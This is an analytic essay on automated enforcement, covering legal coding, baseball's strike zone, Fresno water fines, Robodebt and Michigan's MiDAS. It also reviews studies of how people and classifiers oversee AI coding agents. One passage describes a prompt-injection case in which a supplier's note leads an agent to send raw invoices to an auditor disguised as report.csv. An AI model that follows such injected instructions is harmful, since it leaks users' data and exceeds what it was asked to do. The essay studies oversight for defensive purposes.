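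When the team encoded France's family benefits in this way, they found a bug in the official implementation, a useful result but one from a single set of benefits. Discover Magazine's *Programming Language Converts Laws Into 'Provably Correct' Computer Code* repeats the project's strongest claim in its title. The proof concerns the translation of Catala code into a simpler form that a computer can run. It cannot establish that the lawyer and the programmer understood the statute, which is where the 52 programmers differed. Repeating the speeding experiment with pairs of lawyers and programmers would show whether working together makes their versions agree.

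### A strike zone that differs from the rulebook

Baseball's strike zone left far fewer gaps for programmers to fill than speeding law did, yet Major League Baseball spent seven years working out how to automate it. When a batter does not swing at a pitch, an umpire calls a "strike" if the ball passed through an imaginary box above home plate and a "ball" if it missed. The rulebook sets the bottom of the box just below the batter's kneecap and the top midway between the shoulders and the top of the trousers, measured in the batting stance. In *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) studied the league's trials of a camera system that makes this call. They attended games, read the league's documents and interviewed seven of its executives and eleven fans.

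The cameras could not reliably locate the points on a crouching batter's body that the rulebook uses to define the strike zone, so the league set the top of the zone at 53.5% of the batter's standing height and the bottom at 27%. It had tried tops from 51% to 56%, a range of 3.6 inches for a six-foot batter, which is more than the width of the ball. The league chose partly by watching the effect on play, because fans wanted more action and fewer strikeouts. A smaller zone reduced strikeouts, but it also let more batters walk to first base without hitting the ball.

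In 2019, the league began by enforcing the three-dimensional box described in the rulebook. Players objected to the results, particularly on curveballs, which drop sharply as they cross the plate. A curveball that clips any part of the box is officially a strike, but umpires usually call it a ball. One executive said umpires had warned the league about pitches that nobody would believe were strikes. The league replaced the box with a flat plane and later moved the plane back to the middle of the plate, where such pitches have usually dropped too low to count as strikes. It deliberately departed from the written rule to match how umpires were already calling pitches.

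Wang and colleagues argue for treating the technology as the rule itself rather than as an approximation of the rule, and say evaluators should also ask how people experience the technology. This makes sense for a sport, where rules exist to produce a good contest and the league controls both the rulebook and the cameras. Applying it to public benefits would be dangerous, because it would mean treating the unauthorised rules in Colorado's system as the law.

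### Smart meters and water cops in Fresno

The best evidence from an experiment with real fines comes from Fresno, California, which limited summer lawn watering to three nights a week. All of the city's 114,508 single-family homes had smart meters that reported water use every fifteen minutes, but the city relied on five part-time inspectors to find violations. In the summer of 2016, 68% of households broke the rule at least once, and the city penalised 0.4% of the violations.

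For *Man vs. Machine* (2023), Browne, Gazze and colleagues worked with the city to randomly assign households to different kinds of enforcement from July to September 2018. About 45% stayed with the inspectors and the standard fines, and the rest were split among eleven smaller groups. In nine of these, meters detected the violations, and each group had a different combination of one of three hourly water-use limits and one of three fine levels. The other two groups kept the inspectors but had lower fines. The standard fine was nothing for the first month with a violation, $50 for the second and $100 for the third, regardless of the number of violations in a month.

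Here too, the encoded rule differed from the written one. A meter cannot distinguish a sprinkler from a shower or a washing machine, so the city presumed that any household using more than 300 gallons an hour at a forbidden time was watering outdoors. The researchers also tested limits of 500 and 700 gallons. A household could stay below all three limits while watering a small lawn on the wrong night, or exceed them by filling a pool.

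The table compares households under inspectors and standard fines to the nine automated groups combined. It counts any use above 300 gallons in a forbidden hour as a violation, whatever limit the household faced.

| Outcome | Inspectors | Smart meters |
|---|---|---|
| Households warned during the summer | 2% | 36% |
| Households fined during the summer | 0.1% | 14% |
| Average fines per month | $0.03 | $2.38 |
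| Violations per household per month | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Households with a violation in a given month | 51% | 47% |
| Households that complained in a given month | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Water use fell by 2.9% on average, and by 6.3% in the group with the strictest limit and the full fines. The effect grew from 1.5% in July, before any fines, to 4% in September, and some of it lasted into the autumn, after the restrictions had ended. But nearly half of the households under automated enforcement still exceeded 300 gallons in a given month, even though the meters recorded every instance. Many of them faced a higher limit and so risked no penalty. Browne and colleagues also suggest that some people had set their sprinkler timers at the start of the summer and left them unchanged. They expect a permanent programme would have had a larger effect.

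West, Fairlie and colleagues (2021) found much larger savings, but they measured the response of households that had just learned they were over the limit, whereas Fresno's figure averages over all households, including those that never watered illegally. They compared households just above and just below the cutoff for an automated warning about watering, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike. According to Browne and colleagues, those that received the warning cut their use by 31%. West and colleagues also found that some of the watering moved to unregulated hours, which did not appear to happen in Fresno.

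### Why Fresno went back to inspectors

Browne and colleagues report that automated enforcement raised complaints by 1,102%, but the averages in their results imply a rise of about 640%, from 0.12 to 0.92 complaining households per hundred each month. Although fewer than 1% of households complained to the utility in a given month, the calls overwhelmed the staff, and in August the city suspended penalties for twelve days to clear the backlog.

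Some callers disputed the encoding. Of the 1,370 complaints and disputes that summer, 176 concerned filling, draining or using a pool, pond or home spa. In 22 cases the caller said someone was stealing the water, and 14 callers insisted they had kept to the watering schedule. Others alleged that the meters were faulty or did not want the city to use their data this way. Most callers began by asking why they had received a notice and ended by asking for help with their sprinkler timer, which suggests many had not known they were breaking the rule.

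Many residents also called city council members, some of whom spoke of "Big Brother". The city stopped issuing fines the day after the pilot ended. In April 2019, the council voted unanimously to allow more hours of watering, halve the maximum fine to $100 and raise the hourly limit to 400 gallons. It also banned fines based on meter readings, which returned enforcement to the inspectors.

It is hard to tell whether people objected to automated enforcement or to being caught, because the meters detected every violation of the limit and the inspectors almost none. Among households that received a warning, those under automated enforcement were about 50% more likely to call, which suggests that the number of penalties was not the only cause. But the people caught by inspectors may have differed from those caught by meters, and some callers were annoyed that the experiment had given their neighbours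 a different limit. To separate the two causes, the city would have needed another group, in which inspectors used the meter data to find every violation and reviewed each case before sending a notice.

One remedy for complete enforcement is to lower the fine as detection improves. In Fresno, cutting the fines to a half or a quarter of the standard level had little effect on either water use or calls. Raising the hourly limit reduced the calls, but also the savings. Residents apparently cared more about whether they got a notice than about the size of the fine. However, the fines may have had too little time to matter, since the city imposed them in only two of the three months and added them to the following month's bill.

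Opposition was strongest among wealthy households and likely violators, who had the most to lose and made a disproportionate share of the extra calls. Water use fell by roughly the same percentage in rich and poor areas. In *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, a comment on the experiment, Van Doren calls strict laws that officials seldom enforce "optimal hypocrisy". Such laws please the activists who wanted them, but in Fresno the meters ended the lax enforcement.

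The experiment tested one rule in one city, and Fresno had a long history of hostility to water meters. Residents went to court in 2006 to stop their installation, and the city only agreed to use them for billing when state and federal authorities threatened to withhold water. A city without that history might have kept the programme. The experiment reliably shows that automated detection changed behaviour in Fresno over one summer, but it is much weaker evidence that voters elsewhere would reject it. San Francisco, for example, has kept its speed cameras running past their first year.

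### How people judge automated decisions

Researchers can use survey experiments to separate reactions to a machine from reactions to a penalty by describing the same event to everyone and changing only whether a person or a machine caused it. The book *How Humans Judge Machines* reports such experiments with 5,904 participants, who were randomly assigned to judge either a person's action or a machine's. Participants tended to place responsibility higher up the chain of command when an organisation delegated work to artificial intelligence. This is consistent with what happened in Fresno, where residents took their complaints past the water department to the council, although they might have done the same about an unpopular human inspector.

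People do not judge conduct only by the letter of the law, which is the part a machine can most easily apply. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, found that people can hold someone culpable for violating the spirit of a law even if that person did not technically break it. They might blame a driver who does a legal 30 in fog, for example. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, found that knowing the law could change people's moral view of a driverless car that sacrifices its passenger to save more lives. Huang had earlier found a similar effect for human decision-makers. An automated decision may therefore seem more acceptable when people know that a law requires it, whatever they think of the machine.

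These participants were judging imaginary events, with no money or benefits at stake. Baseball players and coaches had a real interest in the decisions. In a 2024 league survey, only 8% of them wanted the cameras to make every call, while 38% wanted umpires to make them all. The remaining 54% preferred a challenge system, in which the umpire calls every pitch and a team can appeal to the cameras. Fans were more open to full automation, but only 23% chose it.

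Accuracy alone does not explain these preferences. Wang and colleagues interviewed fans who trusted the cameras, including one who put their accuracy at 99%, although the league had published no figure. The fans pointed to the ten-second animation that stadiums show after each challenge, which traces the ball's path past the zone. The animation depicts the encoded zone, so it would look just as convincing if that zone were in the wrong place.

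Under full automation, baseball would also have lost some of the skill of catchers, who move subtly to make a doubtful pitch look like a strike. The challenge system preserves this skill and adds a decision about when to appeal. The league adopted it for every regular-season game in 2026. The system reverses the order of most automated enforcement, where the machine decides first and a person hears the appeal. It also limits corrections, because a team that loses two challenges must accept the umpire's calls for the rest of the game.

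## How well human reviewers catch errors and violations

In the made-up fraud example, reviewers with enough time caught nine in ten of the software's mistaken flags. Real people who check a machine's work usually do much worse. Their performance depends on what they can see, how many cases they have already approved and whether they have a stake in the result.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

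The AI company Anthropic sells a programming tool, Claude Code, whose AI agent edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, the tool used to ask the user's permission before running a command. In August 2026, the company switched most individual and team subscribers to "auto mode", in which a language model classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change.

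A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. The classifier judged the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown.

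| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

The bottom row shows how little the testers would have added as a second check behind the classifier. On its own, the classifier still lets 11% of dangerous commands through, as the developer Simon Willison noted. The testers blocked six of the 116 it allowed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

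Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person must approve many similar requests. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have answered quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, since about 83% of the testers who saw the command early approved it.

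There are good reasons to doubt that developers catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands in their own work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and someone whose customer database was at risk would probably read more carefully. Anthropic sells the product and published the result in an announcement meant to persuade customers. It also didn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The comparison is incomplete without that figure, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, more careful testers would have had to catch over six times as many dangerous commands to match the classifier.

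Anthropic does not claim that the classifier is better than a careful human reviewer. It conceded in an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who actually checks every action. It still advises customers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What approval rates can and cannot show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click by reflex. The rate alone doesn't prove this, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar automated reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It approved 99.1% of the requests that reached it, and boredom can't explain that rate because the reviewer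 is software. An approval rate is informative only when the number of dangerous requests is known, as in the tester study.

How users avoid the prompts is better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of their coworkers had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets any Python program run.

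*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

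In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, which would be a sensible way to ration attention. These answers are self-reported, and the tester study suggests that people overstate how careful they are.

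Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every level of severity.

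Here people were working on their own projects, which addresses one objection to the tester study, but the comparison has other problems. Users chose which mode to work in. If they followed Anthropic's advice and kept manual approval for changes to live systems, the manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if the reviewers were excellent. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag auto-mode sessions more readily for trivial reasons, the harmful share of flagged auto-mode sessions would fall even if auto mode were no safer. Determining which mode is safer would require randomly assigning users to the two modes.

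### Automation bias

The older research concerns people who receive a machine's recommendation but make the decision themselves. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a recommendation without checking it enough. It can lead to errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, or errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a common way to measure the first kind. Researchers ask for a person's own answer, show wrong advice from a machine and count how often the person drops a correct answer for the wrong one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar method to compare people at the West Point academy with the general public. Participants made an identification and then saw an AI system contradict it. They switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases in one group and 9.0% in the other.

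These rates are more reassuring than the 86.4% of testers who approved a dangerous command, though a difference between the tasks probably matters. The West Point participants had already committed to an answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier work, reports that making people decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance on it. With a permission prompt, users see the agent's choice first and are then asked to agree to it.

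The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, and when they thought well of AI. Permission prompts also make approving easier than refusing, since approving takes one keystroke while refusing means working out what the agent should do instead.

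But many of the experiments may exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and gave them questions they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did something close to their real job, the evidence was much weaker or absent. Thirteen studies are too few to prove much, but the pattern is a reason to doubt that results from paid participants, including Anthropic's testers, apply to caseworkers or radiologists.

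### Officials and professionals who supervise algorithms

Many governments let agencies use algorithms in serious matters as long as a person makes the final decision. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies from around the world and argued that they rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways they mostly can't.

Green gives evidence that some officials trusted the machine too much. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in the United States erred in the other direction. They often override software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial, typically to detain someone the software rated safe to release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.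 Explanations of the algorithm's reasoning did not reliably help and sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task from scratch.

Green concluded that if review doesn't work, requiring it makes a bad algorithm look safe and shifts blame from the agency heads who bought the software to front-line staff with little power over it. Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its proposed form of review works, and to win public approval, before using the algorithm.

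The evidence about judges is less clear than the evidence about the police. A face match is either right or wrong, but a judge who detains a defendant against the software's advice may be weighing something the score leaves out. Calling that an error means judging the decision by the encoded rule. The racial disparity is harder to excuse this way. Green also reports an exception from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool helps child-welfare staff decide which families to investigate. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

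*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals would stop an algorithm from discriminating. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to pay back. Then 1,411 professionals in personnel and banking each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. The researchers paid the professionals according to how an applicant they had chosen performed.

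About a third of the professionals chose without AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic AI. Those who chose without AI advice somewhat favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those advised by the generic AI favoured men. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their participants as averse to the algorithm,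 which is the opposite of automation bias. The professionals overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences, but the generic AI's bias still influenced their choices.

This is a problem for regulators who treat frequent disagreement with an algorithm as proof that human review is genuine. Under some of the guidance in Green's survey, for example, a decision counts as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often.

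A hiring experiment at the University of Washington also found that people take on an algorithm's bias. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, or moderately or severely biased by race. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that participants' choices mirrored whatever bias the recommendations had, although the four qualified candidates had equal credentials.

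### When people catch more

Better information makes a large difference for reviewers. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file named report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the violation is visible only in the agent's earlier steps.

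They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and divided the volunteers among four versions of the approval screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
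| The user's original instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The last change, which only rearranged them, may have helped too, but with 20 people per screen the difference could be due to chance. When the violation depended on a chain of steps, reviewers let through 7 of 30 with each of the two fullest screens.

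Reading the extra information takes time. Anthropic says a developer makes dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day. At the median speeds in the table, 100 of them take 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the best screen. It is unclear whether hurrying people makes them defer more to a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* calls the research on time pressure mixed and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

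The volunteers also didn't experience the tedium of real review, because half the requests they saw were unsafe. Suppose only 1 request in 100 is unsafe and reviewers with the best screen perform as they did in the study. Out of 1,000 requests, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones along with 140 harmless ones, so about 95% of their refusals would be mistaken. Few developers would tolerate that for long. The real refusal rate of 3% suggests that they become less suspicious and probably miss more unsafe requests as a result.

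*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best independent check on Anthropic's number. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

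Several features of the study help explain the difference. Yan described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and the session took about 11 minutes. The stakes were also lower and the right answer was more debatable. In the group that approved everything, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Someone who allows an unrequested phone call may want the call, so some of these approvals were not mistakes.

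A second group in the same study reviewed fewer cases. A model cleared 8 of the 18 actions and passed the other 10 to the user, including all 7 that were overreach. These users approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% among those who saw everything. Showing users fewer prompts brought no visible benefit, though 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a longer run and finds that sending more cases to a reviewer who tires can make the system less safe. This result comes from a calculation rather than a trial with people, and the best human evidence for it is the lower rate among Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts.

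Authority to overrule the machine is not enough by itself, since the American judges had plenty of it. Professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed afterwards said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They wanted guidance on when to override the machine and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. Without that feedback, reviewers have little chance of learning from their mistakes. The centre's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends giving reviewers data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the outcomes of the person and the machine together.

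### Approving an action and approving a plan

Claude Code users refuse 3% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. The two tasks require different kinds of judgement. A permission prompt typically shows one command, often in a form that takes expertise to read, and the user has to infer its purpose. A plan describes the whole approach in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what they wanted. The user also reviews it only once, when changing direction is still easy. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveyed the designs in use and found that the bare one-line command, the most common kind of prompt in real products, also gives the user the least information.

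Users may reject a plan because it is too elaborate or uses the wrong database, so the 39% does not show how often people catch danger in plans. Anthropic's testers saw the dangerous command in a permission prompt, so the study did not measure this. To measure it, someone would have to repeat the study with a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

Approving a plan instead of each action also leaves the agent's later actions unchecked. In the invoice example, the user could have approved a good plan to add up the invoices and send the totals, because the agent didn't go wrong until it read the supplier's note. Something still has to check that the agent's actions stay within the plan.

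Users could write standing rules for this, but people in Yan's third group were reluctant to commit themselves. They could decide in advance to always allow, never allow or be asked about spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and they chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group blocked about 40% of overreach, the least of the three groups, and people had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that in commercial products, the only alternative to constant prompts is often an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over.

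Many experienced users watch an agent work instead of approving each action. An Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code, reported by The Decoder, found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners said they interrupt or redirect an agent as it works, and 52.3% said they check the result when it has finished. Watching lets users focus on actions that seem to be going wrong. This works for file edits when the user can restore a saved earlier version, but an agent can delete a customer database or send out raw invoices before the user has read what it is doing.

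## Official inquiries into automated benefits decisions

When automated enforcement harms enough people, a government may order an inquiry that can demand internal documents and question officials. Inquiries and lawsuits have produced a detailed record of three such failures: Australia's Robodebt scheme, Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In Australia and Michigan, software issued debts and fraud findings that no official had looked at. In the Netherlands, officials made the decisions, although many people blame the scandal on an algorithm.

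### A year's wages divided by 26

Australians on income support report their earnings each fortnight and receive less when they earn more. Some report too little. Employers also tell the tax office what they paid each worker, but that figure covers a whole year. When approving compensation for Robodebt's victims in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge Beach (2026) explained how the scheme converted annual income into fortnightly amounts. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services spread a person's income evenly over the fortnights of a period and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the department suspected an overpayment.

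The Social Security Act bases the benefit on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In a simplified example that does not use the real rates, the benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $300. A woman works from July to December for $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses her job, correctly reports no income for the next 13 fortnights, and receives $500 in each. Over the year she earns $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight.

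| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | $0 | $500 |
| Averaged pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | $150 | $150 |

From the averaged figures, the program calculates that she should have received 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 300) = $150 a fortnight. It finds an overpayment of $350 in each of 13 fortnights, for a total debt of $4,550, which a 10% penalty raises to $5,005. She actually owes nothing. By the same arithmetic, she would have qualified for $1,950 during the months she worked, but the scheme checked only for overpayments.

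Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. It goes wrong for people who move in and out of work, the group unemployment benefits mainly exist to support. It also works badly for students because, as Austaxpolicy points out, the Australian tax and academic years don't coincide. Professor Peter Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017 and later analysed the government's data for the Royal Commission on the scheme. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking in 2017 that "they can't possibly have done that".

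The department often averaged wages over the employment dates the employer had given, instead of the full year. If the woman's employer had given exact dates, the program would have spread her wages over July to December and found no debt. But the dates were sometimes wrong, and then she had to prove it.

### How the burden of proof moved

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who noticed a mismatch would contact the recipient, examine the file and, if necessary, use legal powers to get records from the employer. The officer had to establish that a debt existed. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but only in limited circumstances and often after the person had agreed that the average matched what they earned. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces passages from the Royal Commission's report that describe how each of these steps changed.

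Under the scheme, the department gave the recipient an income figure from the tax office and told them to explain online why it differed from the income they had reported. If they didn't reply, or couldn't document their answer, the program averaged the income and raised a debt. The department could deduct money from a current recipient's benefits if they had not arranged repayment within 28 days. It could seize a former recipient's tax refund, and it sent the vast majority of these seizure notices automatically.

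A recipient might need payslips from a casual job that had ended five years earlier, though nobody had told them at the time to keep any. The department had the power to ask the employer for them but chose not to. If a recipient didn't reply, the department treated that as evidence of a debt, even though its letter might have gone to an old address. A whistleblower from the benefits office said in 2017 that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against documents that recipients or employers had already supplied.

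Robodebt also widened the search for overpayments. For each of the first three tax years it covered, officers had already reviewed about 20,000 files with mismatches, and the commission thought these had probably yielded most of the real overpayments. Robodebt pursued 866,857 possible overpayments from the same three years. This larger pool had fewer real debts in it, and searching such a pool can lead a system to penalise mostly innocent people. At the scheme's peak in 2017, the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, according to *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens, a political party. Officers had previously reviewed about that many files for each tax year.

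Some recipients did owe the money. The court settlement has a category for people whose debt, once the department recalculated it properly, was at least as large as the amount it had taken from them. The department still had no lawful basis for demanding the money, because it had relied on averaging.

### Five years of warnings

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. By March the cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and included a false statement that officials would assess income as before. If the results of a later pilot held at full scale, 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

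After newspapers reported on the scheme, the department paused it in January 2017, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. The two departments concealed or misdescribed the 2014 advice, and in April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful, so it resumed. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears appeals against benefits decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed. The government stopped using the method in November 2019, two months after its own Solicitor-General had advised that it was unlawful.

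By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, roughly $4,100 each, and had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It cancelled the debts and repaid the money. A first settlement in 2021 added $112 million. The second, which Beach approved in June 2026, adds up to $548.5 million, including $60 million for running the payments and $13.5 million for legal costs. Most victims who had repaid money can take a fixed $1,750 or try to prove larger losses. The administrator expects to pay the last claims by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

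The government expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission instead found a net cost of $565 million, a figure the Australian Greens cite, and the second settlement could take this to about $1.1 billion. Several people died by suicide after receiving a debt, and the second settlement lets those close to them claim for psychiatric illness caused by the death.

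The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations and referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. The agency's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who had authorised work on the plan as minister and later became prime minister. The agency did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because the key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court. Both findings concern what officials told other officials, and the program itself did what they had asked of it.

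### Fraud by default in Michigan

Under Michigan law, a person commits unemployment fraud by knowingly misrepresenting or hiding something to get benefits. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state used a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether someone had committed fraud. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes the process step by step in its ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

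MiDAS compared a claim with the employer's records and flagged any discrepancy. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, by post or through an online account, with a deadline of 10 or 14 days. If no answer arrived in time, it recorded a finding of intentional fraud. If the claimant did answer, the program followed a "logic tree", a fixed series of yes-or-no branches, and certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud even when the claimant had denied any intent. The program could not assess intent, although the legal definition of fraud depended on it.

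The employers' figures were also often too coarse. Many covered a quarter of a year, while people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency spread the wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks. Someone who lost a job halfway through a quarter would appear to have earned wages while claiming benefits. Robodebt involved the same mistake, with income spread over 26 fortnights.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. Ten months later an examiner opened a fraud case, and the system posted a questionnaire to an online account that she no longer had much reason to check. In May 2015, because she had not replied, the agency found that she had committed fraud. It demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380, four times that amount. The state legislature, not the software, had set the penalty. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails.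 This was careless, but it happened after her benefits had ended and is not evidence that she lied to get them.

A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the state on the design. It suggested the averaging for cases where neither the employer nor the claimant gave usable information, and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff thought fraud findings were too punitive. The agency followed this advice, but not the firm's recommendations that an examiner review the system's proposed decisions and that the questionnaire avoid suggesting that a reply was voluntary.

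### What the 93% counted

The 93% error rate that news reports often give for MiDAS is correct for a particular group of cases. In 2016 the state re-examined 22,427 fraud findings and overturned 20,965 (93.5%), according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) reported that the computer had made these findings alone. They made up about two-fifths of the 53,633 cases then under discussion.

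The state then reviewed the remaining cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results, and the last column here is calculated from its percentages.

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
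| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

So 85% is the better figure for the computer acting alone, and 70% for the whole programme. Both exclude the 4,955 cases that had already gone through an appeal. Like the 69% in the made-up fraud example, they measure the proportion of penalties that were wrong. They don't measure the share of all claimants whom the system wrongly accused, because the state reviewed only people it had penalised.

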